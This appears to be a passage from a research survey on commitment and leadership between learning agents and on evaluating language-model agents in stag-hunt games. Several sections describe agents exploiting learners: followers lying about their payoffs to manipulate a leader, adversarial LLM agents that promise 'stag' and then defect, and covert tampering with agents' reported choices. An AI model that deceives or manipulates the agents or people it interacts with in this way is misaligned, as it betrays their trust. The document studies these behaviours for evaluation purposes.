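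A second leader ran an online platform where two sellers set prices with Q-learning. It committed to a rule for choosing which sellers to display, without knowing their costs. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get minus the price they pay, averaged 0.697 over 25 runs, 8.4% more than under the best fixed price cap. Five runs did worse than the cap. A simple rule with two tuned price limits scored 0.736, better than the average run and slightly worse than the median. The method can evidently produce good commitments, but anyone using it should train several leaders and test them on new followers before choosing one.

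The third experiment shows the benefit of leading most directly. Two agents each play the arcade game *Space Invaders*, and one can sell its scarce ammunition to the other, whose points count ten times as much. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained 25 leaders as the seller and 25 as the buyer.

| Leader | Average price | Seller's payoff | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 0.656 | 3.28 | 1.02 |
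| Buyer | 0.235 | 1.17 | 2.43 |

Whoever leads takes most of the gain from trade. The total is also higher when the seller leads, but this may reflect how well the separately trained agents shoot.

### Who ends up leading

When agents have different owners, nobody assigns the roles. Schipper argues that a player who faces a learner should teach it instead of learning too. Suppose the column player learns from its own payoffs and the actions it sees, but not from the row player's payoffs, and its learning rule reaches a Nash equilibrium whenever the game has a pure one. The row player can then act as if its payoffs from U were 3 against L and 5 against R. In that imaginary game, U is always better than D, and the only equilibrium is (U, R). The column player can't distinguish this game from the real one, so it learns to play R, and the row player's real payoff is 3 instead of 2.

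Teaching helps the column player here, but in Schipper's own example, a simplified market with two firms, it raises the teacher's payoff from 13 to 15 and lowers the learner's from 13 to 7. Therefore, no such learning rule is a best response to itself in every game. The stag hunt belongs to a class of games without this conflict, because one outcome is best for both players. Schipper constructs a rule that finds that outcome, so neither player can gain by teaching.

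Real learners may not reach equilibrium in every game, but many have *no regret*, meaning that any amount by which their average payoff trails that of the best single action in hindsight shrinks toward zero over time. Deng, Schneider and Sivan show in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) that, under mild assumptions, a player can secure at least its Stackelberg payoff against any such learner, but cannot secure more if the learner has only two actions.

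The leader game shows how tight that limit is. Suppose the follower picks whichever action has done better so far. The row player plays U for 100 rounds, which builds up R's record, then D for 200. The follower keeps playing R until the two actions' records are level, at the end of the 300 rounds. The row player gets 3 in 100 rounds and 4 in 200, an average of 3.67. Both players average what they would get from the best mixed commitment, even though the follower earns nothing for the last 200 rounds and seems to have been tricked.

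With three or more actions, a learner that relies on past averages can lose more than that. Deng and colleagues show that *no-swap-regret* learners are safe. Such a learner also checks, for each action it has used, whether switching to another action every time it used that one would have given a higher payoff. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) adds that the leader's extra gain can fade very slowly as swap regret shrinks, and that games with hidden information need a stronger condition. In the running game the extra gain fades quickly, and a follower with an average swap regret of 0.03 gives the leader at most 0.01 above 3.67.

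A leader that doesn't know the follower's payoffs must find the right commitment as well as hold to it. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows how to find it by watching a no-regret learner, but the number of rounds may grow exponentially with the number of best responses the leader needs to see. In one family of games, the search takes exponentially many rounds against learners that rely on past averages, but a manageable number against no-swap-regret learners, which are also harder to exploit.

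These results assume that one player plans and the other follows a fixed learning rule. *Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) lets both players choose their algorithms strategically. If one player knows the payoffs exactly, there is always an equilibrium between algorithms in which it gets its Stackelberg payoff. The other player, if only partly informed, may not get its own Stackelberg payoff in any equilibrium. Either it can't learn enough from the play, or using what it learned would make the informed player switch to an algorithm that hides that information. When both are uncertain, the player with worse information can do better than the other if it can identify the game faster.

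### Two leaders

If teaching benefits the teacher, both owners may try it, which is harmful in some games but not others. In the leader game, the column player's best commitment is L, because the row player responds to anything with D. If the row player meanwhile commits to U, the outcome is (U, L), with payoffs of 1 and 0, the lowest total in the table. If the row player uses its best mixed commitment instead, the payoffs are 1.67 and 0.67. In both cases, each player gets less than at the ordinary equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two leaders both commit to stag and get 4 each.

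Levi and colleagues call a game *non-coincidental* if the two players' leader strategies don't form a Nash equilibrium. Their main example is Chicken. Driving straight pays 1 if the other driver swerves, so two leaders both drive straight and each gets −100. Levi and colleagues call the difference between these payoffs, 101, the arrogance penalty. In the running leader game, with pure commitments, the penalty is 2 for the row player and 1 for the column player.

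Their remedy keeps the assumption that the other player will best-respond but changes what the leader maximises. An *egalitarian* leader maximises the lower of the two payoffs, and a *fair* leader minimises the gap between them. Two egalitarian leaders in chicken both choose the mixed equilibrium and avoid the certain crash. In the tandem game, with forces limited to a range, caring only about oneself is worse whatever the other leader does:

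| First leader's goal | Second leader's goal | First leader's payoff | Second leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | Own payoff | −30 | −30 |
| Own payoff | Egalitarian | −6.24 | −11.24 |
| Egalitarian | Egalitarian | 0 | 0 |

No single goal works everywhere, so Levi and colleagues let an agent choose among the three by trial and error over many complete learning runs. In chicken, it learned to pursue its own payoff against an ordinary learner but not against a copy of itself. This method requires resetting both agents after each run, which is easy in simulation but usually impossible after deployment.

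The menu must also contain a goal that suits the game. In the running leader game, none of the three goals solves the problem, because the column player expects D in response to everything and prefers L against D under all three. Maximising the sum of the payoffs does solve it, because the row player then commits to U and the column player to R, as they do when both agents weigh each other's payoffs equally.

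*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* studied agents that can also predict how the other will respond to them. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation paid 30 and mutual defection 10, two LOLA agents with a look-ahead rate of 3 averaged 29.8. The same abilities caused conflict in a version of chicken that paid each agent 30 if both swerved and −30 if both went straight. An agent with a look-ahead rate of 3 averaged 33 against one with a rate of 1, which averaged 9.8. But an agent with a rate of 10 averaged only 1 against the agent with a rate of 3, so looking further ahead didn't always help.

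When both agents used a large look-ahead rate and the simpler approximate formula, they often both went straight. SOS didn't prevent this because it only limits shaping that opposes LookAhead, and in a head-on crash LookAhead itself predicts that the other driver is about to swerve.

### Followers that misreport their payoffs

A follower can exploit the leader's learning too. If the column player behaves as if its payoff from (U, L) were 1.9 instead of 0, it plays R only when the leader's probability of D is below 1/11. A leader that tests different commitments will settle at about that probability. The follower's real payoff then rises from 0.67 to 1.82, and the leader's falls from 3.67 to 3.09. The lie also raises their combined payoff, so it isn't obvious that a builder responsible for both agents should stop it.

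The leader can do much worse. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a follower raises its payoff from 0.1 to 1 by lying, while the leader's payoff drops from 0.9 to zero. The paper shows more generally that a follower can induce any outcome that gives the leader at least its *maximin* payoff, the most the leader can guarantee itself whatever the follower does. In the running game this is 2, which the leader gets by always playing D. The follower's lying can therefore remove the first-mover advantage completely, but it can't push the leader below its maximin payoff.

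Checking the follower's responses for consistency gives the leader only limited protection against lying. A follower that punishes every commitment except one gives responses that fit no payoff table, and the leader might notice. But Birmpas and colleagues show that a follower can achieve just as much with responses that fit a single false table, and that it can calculate such a table efficiently.

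*Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) shows that a follower can learn the best lie about its own payoffs without knowing the leader's in advance. The follower reports different payoffs and watches what the leader commits to, and a manageable number of these experiments is enough. The leader in the paper treats each report as coming from a new follower, as a platform might if one person opened many accounts, so verifying identities would make the experiments harder. Designing the best defence against such lies is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

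The follower does lose something by lying while the leader is still testing. If the leader in the running game tries *p* = 0.3, a lying follower has to play L and accept 0.3 when R would have given it 1.4. That loss of 1.1 is less than the follower gains in one round after the lie succeeds, so only a very impatient follower would stop lying. Chen and colleagues point to earlier work in which a leader that is more patient than its follower can get honest responses.

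In *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about learning, even when followers are fully strategic and as patient as the leader. Their leader commits in advance to how it will use what it learns. In random games, the probability that the leader gains from learning approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. The well-known exception is a seller facing one buyer with a fixed, private valuation. The seller can't do better by changing prices over time than by charging the best single price every time. The result for random games is compatible with the worst cases that Birmpas and colleagues describe, so a builder still has to find out which kind of game the agents are in.

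### Checking a trained leader

Researchers can test whether the follower observes the commitment by freezing the leader at several policies and checking whether the follower's response changes. In the leader game, a follower should play R against a row player fixed at U and L against one fixed at D. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran this test before training their arcade leaders. The buyer bought all five bullets at prices up to 0.5 and none at a price of 1.

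The leader also needs testing against other leaders, including agents trained by the same method to lead from the opposite role. If both agents settle below their payoffs at the ordinary equilibrium, they are probably both waiting for the other to follow. One of them needs a rule for giving up its commitment. In the leader game, a row player that goes back to D after a run of low payoffs returns the pair to payoffs of 2 and 1.

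The last check is whether the follower does worse than it would if nobody led. If it does, as under the best mixed commitment in the leader game, the follower's owner has a reason to withdraw it. A builder who wants both sides to gain can cap the leader's probability of D below one half.

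## Testing language model agents in stag hunts

A language model agent's weights usually stay fixed while it plays a game. Developers train them beforehand, on large amounts of text and then on feedback. Without gradient steps during play, there is no basin of attraction to calculate. If an agent hunts stag in one round and hare in the next, the text it reads has usually changed, because the record of past rounds is longer or another agent has sent a message.

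The agent's choice depends on its training, the prompt (the text that contains the rules and instructions), the history and the messages. An evaluator can change everything except the training within minutes, so these agents are quick to test. Results are hard to compare, however, because two teams rarely write the same prompt.

### How sure the members of a group must be

Many of the experiments use groups in which a single hare hunter ruins the hunt. Suppose a successful hunt pays each stag hunter *G*, a failed one pays *F*, and a hare always pays *H*. An agent should hunt stag if it puts the chance that enough others will hunt above

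(*H* − *F*) / (*G* − *F*).

In a four-agent hunt that pays 10 for success, 0 for failure and 3 for a hare, hunting stag has the higher expected payoff only if the chance that all three partners hunt is above 0.3. If the partners decide independently and are equally likely to hunt, each must hunt with a probability above the cube root of 0.3, or about 67%. In a ten-agent hunt that pays 20, 0 and 12 for the same outcomes, the chance that all nine partners hunt must be above 0.6, so each must hunt with a probability above about 94%.

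Some stag hunts need only part of the group to hunt. In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) calculate the chance that such a hunt succeeds by adding up the probabilities of every case in which enough of the others hunt. The payoff is 4 for a successful hunt, 0 for a failed one and 2 for not hunting, so hunting has the higher expected payoff only when success is more likely than not.

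| Hunt | Required chance of success | Required probability for each partner, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents, all needed | 30% | 67% |
| Ten agents, all needed | 60% | 94% |
| Five agents, three needed | 50% | 39% |
| Five agents, all needed | 50% | 84% |

Independence is a strong assumption for language models because copies of one model with the same prompt tend to choose alike. If the three partners in the four-agent hunt always make the same choice, an agent needs only 30% confidence that each partner will hunt stag, instead of 67%. Testing copies together can therefore make cooperation look easier than it would be in a mixed group.

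### One word before the hunt

Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, ran the four-agent hunt with Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3. Each game lasted three rounds, although the prompt specified ten. The cooperation rate rose from 0% without messages to 96.7% when every agent could first broadcast a single word. Groups of two same-family pairs cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% with them. The agents quickly settled on the word "stag", which made up 73% of the messages in cooperative rounds.

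Hunting hare yields 3 in this game whatever the others do, so Aumann's argument against promises doesn't apply. The result therefore doesn't show whether messages would work in the running game, where the argument does apply.

The prompts also differed, because only the message version's prompt included the goal of sending a word that would "help you coordinate with others". Some of the jump may come from that instruction. An experiment could test this by keeping the instruction but replacing every word the agents receive with an unrelated one.

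Madmoun and Lahlou suggest that models from the same family share habits that help them coordinate. Group composition might also explain the gap between 0% and 52.2%. Every mixed group contained all four models, so one model that always chose hare would have made every hunt fail. A group drawn from two families could leave that model out.

The same paper compares messages with a curriculum, in which agents first play a series of simpler games. After each game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a short lesson that went into the prompts for the next one. The researchers tested the curriculum in a ten-round public goods game, not in the stag hunt. In the public goods game, four players contribute to a pot, which is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, and players can pay to punish each other. The full curriculum cut the average payoff by 27%, from 211.7 to 153.6.

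But messages did no better in that game. They raised contributions from 48% to 71% and cut the average payoff by 31%, from 184.4 to 127.5. The paper's contrast between helpful messages and harmful training comes largely from testing them in different games. Madmoun and Lahlou also tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o1-preview, again in the public goods game.

In the curriculum experiment, the early games were short prisoner's dilemmas in which defecting gave the higher payoff, and agents carried that lesson into a later game where it did harm. When bland advice such as "Consider your options carefully" replaced the lessons, the average payoff rose to 251.1, even though the agents played the same sequence of games. An agent with a memory could bring the same pessimism about cooperation to a stag hunt, though nobody has tested that here.

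### When a promise turns out to be false

*Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) extended the hunt to five rounds with the same four models. In some games, one or two agents were adversaries that always broadcast "stag" and then took the hare. Another version had one adversary that took the hare only half the time. Each condition had 20 games.

| Condition | Other agents hunting stag, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Rounds in which all four hunted |
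|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 98% | 91% | 85% | 77% |
| One adversary | 98% | 43% | 38% | 0% |
| Two adversaries | 100% | 23% | 33% | 0% |
| One adversary, half the time | 97% | 62% | 48% | 12% |

The two zeros were inevitable, because the hunt needs everyone and an adversary never hunts. We can learn about the models from the honest agents' choices instead. By round 5, these agents had seen the same partner break its word four times, yet more than a third of them still hunted stag and gave up a guaranteed 3 points.

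The half-time adversary poses a harder problem. If the three honest agents all keep hunting, the hunt succeeds half the time and their average payoff is 5 each, well above the 3 from a hare. But hunting is worthwhile for an honest agent only if it expects each of the other two to hunt with a probability above 77%. They hunted only 62% of the time in round 2, which made the hare the better choice, and their average payoff over the game was 2.37. The adversary alone would have cut their payoff from 10 to 5, and their failure to keep hunting together roughly halved it again.

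Liu and colleagues show why an evaluator should record choices separately from outcomes. They tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, in groups of copies that played one, two or four rounds. Agents chose in turn, and each could read the earlier agents' reports. The program secretly reversed some agents' choices, both in the public record and when calculating payoffs.

In the five-agent hunt that needs three, 97% of hunts succeeded when the program reversed one agent's choices, but only 12% did when it reversed four agents' choices. With four reversed, the models' original choices would still have produced a successful hunt 78% of the time, so the low success rate doesn't show that they had almost stopped cooperating. The 78% isn't the success rate without tampering, because later agents had already read false reports.

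### What agents know about one another

In games without an adversary, El Mir and colleagues also limited which messages agents could see. When every agent saw every message, all four agents hunted stag in 70% of rounds. That rate fell to 5% in a ring, where the agents knew they could see only two neighbours' messages, and to 0% in a star, where the outer agents saw only the central agent's message. When the researchers did not tell the agents about the limits, the rate was 100% both with full visibility and in the ring, and 80% in the star.

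El Mir and colleagues conclude that agents fail because they reason about what they can't see, not because they lack information. The perfect score in the undisclosed ring fits that conclusion. But the undisclosed versions also left out the number of players. Agents that could see every message went from 70% to 100% when only the wording changed, so the prompt accounts for part of the difference. An agent in the ring may have assumed that the two senders it saw were its only partners, in which case it would need only 55% confidence in each instead of 67%.

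In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) removed messages and varied how many of its peers' past actions each agent could see. Ten copies of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, played the ten-agent hunt for 20 rounds, with 12 groups at each level of information. The groups' average score, which counts early rounds more heavily, was 2,082 when agents saw none of their peers' individual actions and 2,408 when they saw all of them. The trend across the levels in between was not statistically significant.

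For comparison, a group that always hunted stag together would score 2,566, and one that always took hares would score 1,540. The groups without peer information lost about as much as a group would if one agent spoiled its first two or three hunts by taking a hare. That loss is larger than Ilami and Heydari suggest when they call the groups' play near-optimal. More information may have made little difference because every agent already learned after each round how many had taken a hare, and it hardly matters which ones did when the hunt needs everyone.

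A small model hunted stag even though it needed 94% confidence in each partner to justify that choice. This may not be a sign of trust, because the prompt included the statement that when the group coordinates on stag, "everyone earns far more than by hunting Hare". The model may have followed this as a recommendation without weighing the risk. Ilami and Heydari required all ten agents to hunt after pilot runs in which the model coordinated too easily under less demanding rules. Their stag hunt therefore serves as a control for the other games in the study and can't show how the model responds to rising risk.

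### Differences between models

The broadest comparison is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), which covers 25 models and 38 games. Two of the games are ten-round, two-player stag hunts. In the standard one, the payoffs are 4 for joint stag, 3 for taking the hare while the partner hunts stag, 0 for hunting stag alone and 2 for joint hare. In the riskier one, they are 5, 4, 0 and 3. By the two-player formula, the thresholds are 67% and 75%, so the second hunt is only slightly riskier.

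Affonso found that models differed little in coordination, with rates between 62% and 85%. These rates pool the stag hunts with four other games, including matching pennies, where one player wants the choices to differ. They also count how often two players choose the same action, so a pair that always takes hares scores as well as a pair that always hunts stag. The headline cooperation rates, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, come from prisoner's dilemmas and similar games. Neither set of rates measures how often a model hunts stag, but someone could calculate that from the raw choices, which are public.

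The nine most advanced models in the study played only against fixed programs, facing each program once in each game. In the stag hunts, those programs always chose one action, always chose the other, or alternated between the two. This tests whether a model adapts to an obvious pattern, which is easier than guessing what an unfamiliar partner will do.

El Mir and colleagues found sharper differences in how models react to a broken promise. Mixtral and DeepSeek switched to the hare for the rest of the game in all 32 of their games with an adversary, while Qwen did so in 2 of 15 and Llama in 3 of 13. Models that tended to switch earned 2.42 per round, and the others earned 0.45. The researchers describe these as stable types, but GPT-4o's reaction varied. It switched permanently in all 27 of its games in groups of four, but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five and six. The size and make-up of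 the group evidently affect the reaction too.

A line in the prompt can affect how agents play as much as the choice of model does. In *NetworkGames* (2025), agents with assigned personality types cooperated 53% of the time on average in a stag hunt with a risk threshold of one third. "Feeling" types cooperated significantly more often than "thinking" types.

Justus and Baber (2025), in *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates*, tested whether language models can stand in for people. Two hunters share a five-by-five grid with a stag and two hares, and a hunter gets 5 points for catching the stag with its partner or 1 for catching a hare. The prompt gave the model each hunter's distance from the stag and the nearest hare, and the model answered "Stag" or "Hare" for 15 layouts. The prompt didn't include a payoff for a failed hunt. If that payoff is zero, hunting the stag has the higher expected payoff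 when the partner's chance of joining is above 20%.

Llama 3.1 70B and Mixtral 8x22B agreed fairly well with two expert judges, scoring 0.60 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B answered "Stag" to almost everything. The 30 human participants scored only 0.07. The two larger models were therefore far closer to the experts than to the people they were supposed to replace, which is a problem for training agents to work with human partners.

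Justus and Baber could move the models towards hare or stag by adding a line such as "You are risk averse". This varies the models' choices, but a designer would still need human data to know which mixture of attitudes is realistic. In a final experiment, the models moved a hunter around the grid one step at a time. Justus and Baber judged the paths similar to those of ten human players, but they compared only selected examples and didn't measure the similarity.

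### Language models as leaders

Experiments in which one language model commits and another responds are harder to find. Several papers from 2026 use Stackelberg games to train or steer language models, but they don't measure what a leader gains by committing.

- In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), leader and follower both start from a small Qwen model and keep learning, with the follower's learning rate set at 2.5 times the leader's. The follower reads the leader's response before writing its own. The game rewards disagreement among five models that predict which response people would prefer.
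- *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) trains several models together and reports their scores on tasks such as instruction following.
- In *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026), a leader's signal influences how many resources a follower model uses, without setting the amount directly.

Garrido-Merchán lists frozen weights as the machine-learning counterpart of a credible commitment. Frozen weights aren't enough for a language model, because a new message can change its next action, so a program outside the model has to hold the action fixed. Liu and colleagues' games are still stag hunts, but they come close to this, since an agent's report counts as its action and later agents read it before they choose. Honest agents hunted more often after seeing more stag reports, but this is a correlation.

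An evaluator can test models directly by having two of them play the running leader game in three versions: both choose at once, the row player announces U but can still change its mind, or the row player announces U and the program enforces it. If both models respond to the payoffs, they should get 2 and 1 in the first two versions and 3 and 2 in the third. Comparing the last two versions isolates the effect of binding the leader. The evaluator could also ask the row player whether it wants to be bound, which would show whether it understands the value of commitment. If both players can bind themselves, the test should also record clashes between rival leaders.

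### A test procedure

A model may have read about the stag hunt many times, so if it hunts stag in the textbook version, it could be recalling the recommended answer. The procedure below changes one feature of the game at a time to find out what the model's choice depends on. It uses the stag hunt from the running example, but works for any game whose payoff table the evaluator knows.

Testing should start with a partner whose behaviour is known, described to the agent as a program that hunts stag with a stated probability. Hare is the better choice at 80% and stag at 95%. These questions have right answers, so they separate arithmetic errors from doubts about a partner. The prompt should ask the agent to maximise its average payoff, because a cautious agent could otherwise reasonably prefer hare at both levels.

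**Vary the threshold.** Use an unknown partner and change one payoff at a time:

| Version | Changed payoff | Risk threshold | What the payoffs favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag always better | 2 for hunting alone | None | Stag |
| Low risk | 0.5 for hunting alone | 33% | Stag, unless the partner seems unreliable |
| Running game | None | 91.7% | Hare, unless the partner seems very reliable |
| Hare always better | 5 for taking the hare while the partner hunts | None | Hare |

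An agent that hunts stag in all four versions is ignoring the payoffs or maximising something else, such as the pair's total. The change in the share of stag choices between the second and third versions matters more than either share alone. *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026) similarly gives human players higher scores when their choices respond more strongly to how attractive coordination is.

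Researchers can replace "stag" and "hare" with neutral letters and randomise both the letters and their order, as Affonso did. They can also remove phrases that recommend an action, such as "best collective outcome" or "safe". As a further test, they can swap the original names, calling the risky action "hare". If the agent follows the name, it is recalling the story.

Presenting the stag hunt through a new story makes a stronger test. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two agents choose between making a query and answering locally. Each gets 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both answer locally. If only one queries, that agent gets −0.10 and the other gets 0.50. Querying is therefore better only if the partner queries with probability above 90%, a threshold close to the running game's. The evaluator can move this threshold by changing only the cost of a query. With no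 cost, it is 70%. Once the cost rises above 0.15, answering locally is better whatever the partner does.

A test should **vary the agent's partners**, pairing it with a copy of itself, with other models and with fixed programs that always hunt the stag, never hunt it or break a promise once. Copies should never be the only partners. The test should record the first round separately, because it shows what the agent expects before it has any evidence. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a stag hunt among copies and scores it by efficiency, which measures where the agents' payoffs fall between the lowest and highest possible. If that scale used the pair's total payoff, a pair that always took hares in the running game would score 60%, so the test should also report the share of rounds in which both agents hunt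 the stag.

Researchers can test the effect of messages by running the game with no messages, with real messages, and with unrelated words in place of the messages, while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They can repeat this in a game where hunting hare gives the same payoff whatever the partner does and in one where it gives a higher payoff if the partner hunts stag. The difference between the two games shows whether the agent still keeps its promises to hunt stag when a trusting partner makes hare more rewarding.

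In every condition, the evaluator should log each agent's original choice, the action the program carried out and the payoff. The evaluator should count games rather than rounds, since rounds within a game influence each other. Small samples leave a lot of room for error. For example, a pair that cooperates in 14% of games has about a one in 20 chance of never cooperating in 20 games. If the model's settings make it give the same answer every time, the evaluator should vary the prompt's wording and order instead of repeating it.

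### From the test to a deployed agent

Results from these tests apply to one version of a model, with a particular prompt and particular partners. The tests can show that an agent follows labels or keeps choosing stag with a partner that never does, and a developer would want to know either before giving it shared work. They can't show how often the agent will cooperate once deployed, because deployed agents rarely see a payoff table and may not recognise that a task has the structure of a stag hunt.

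A developer can narrow this gap by building the hunt out of the agent's real task, with its usual instructions, tools and memory. The developer then has to get the payoffs from trial runs. It is also worth comparing the agent's play with and without notes from earlier jobs, because Madmoun and Lahlou's lessons changed play so much.

The results also may not hold for newer versions of a model, which can behave very differently. Most of the hunts above used models released in 2024. In Affonso's cooperation games, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer who upgrades the model behind an agent should run the whole procedure again.
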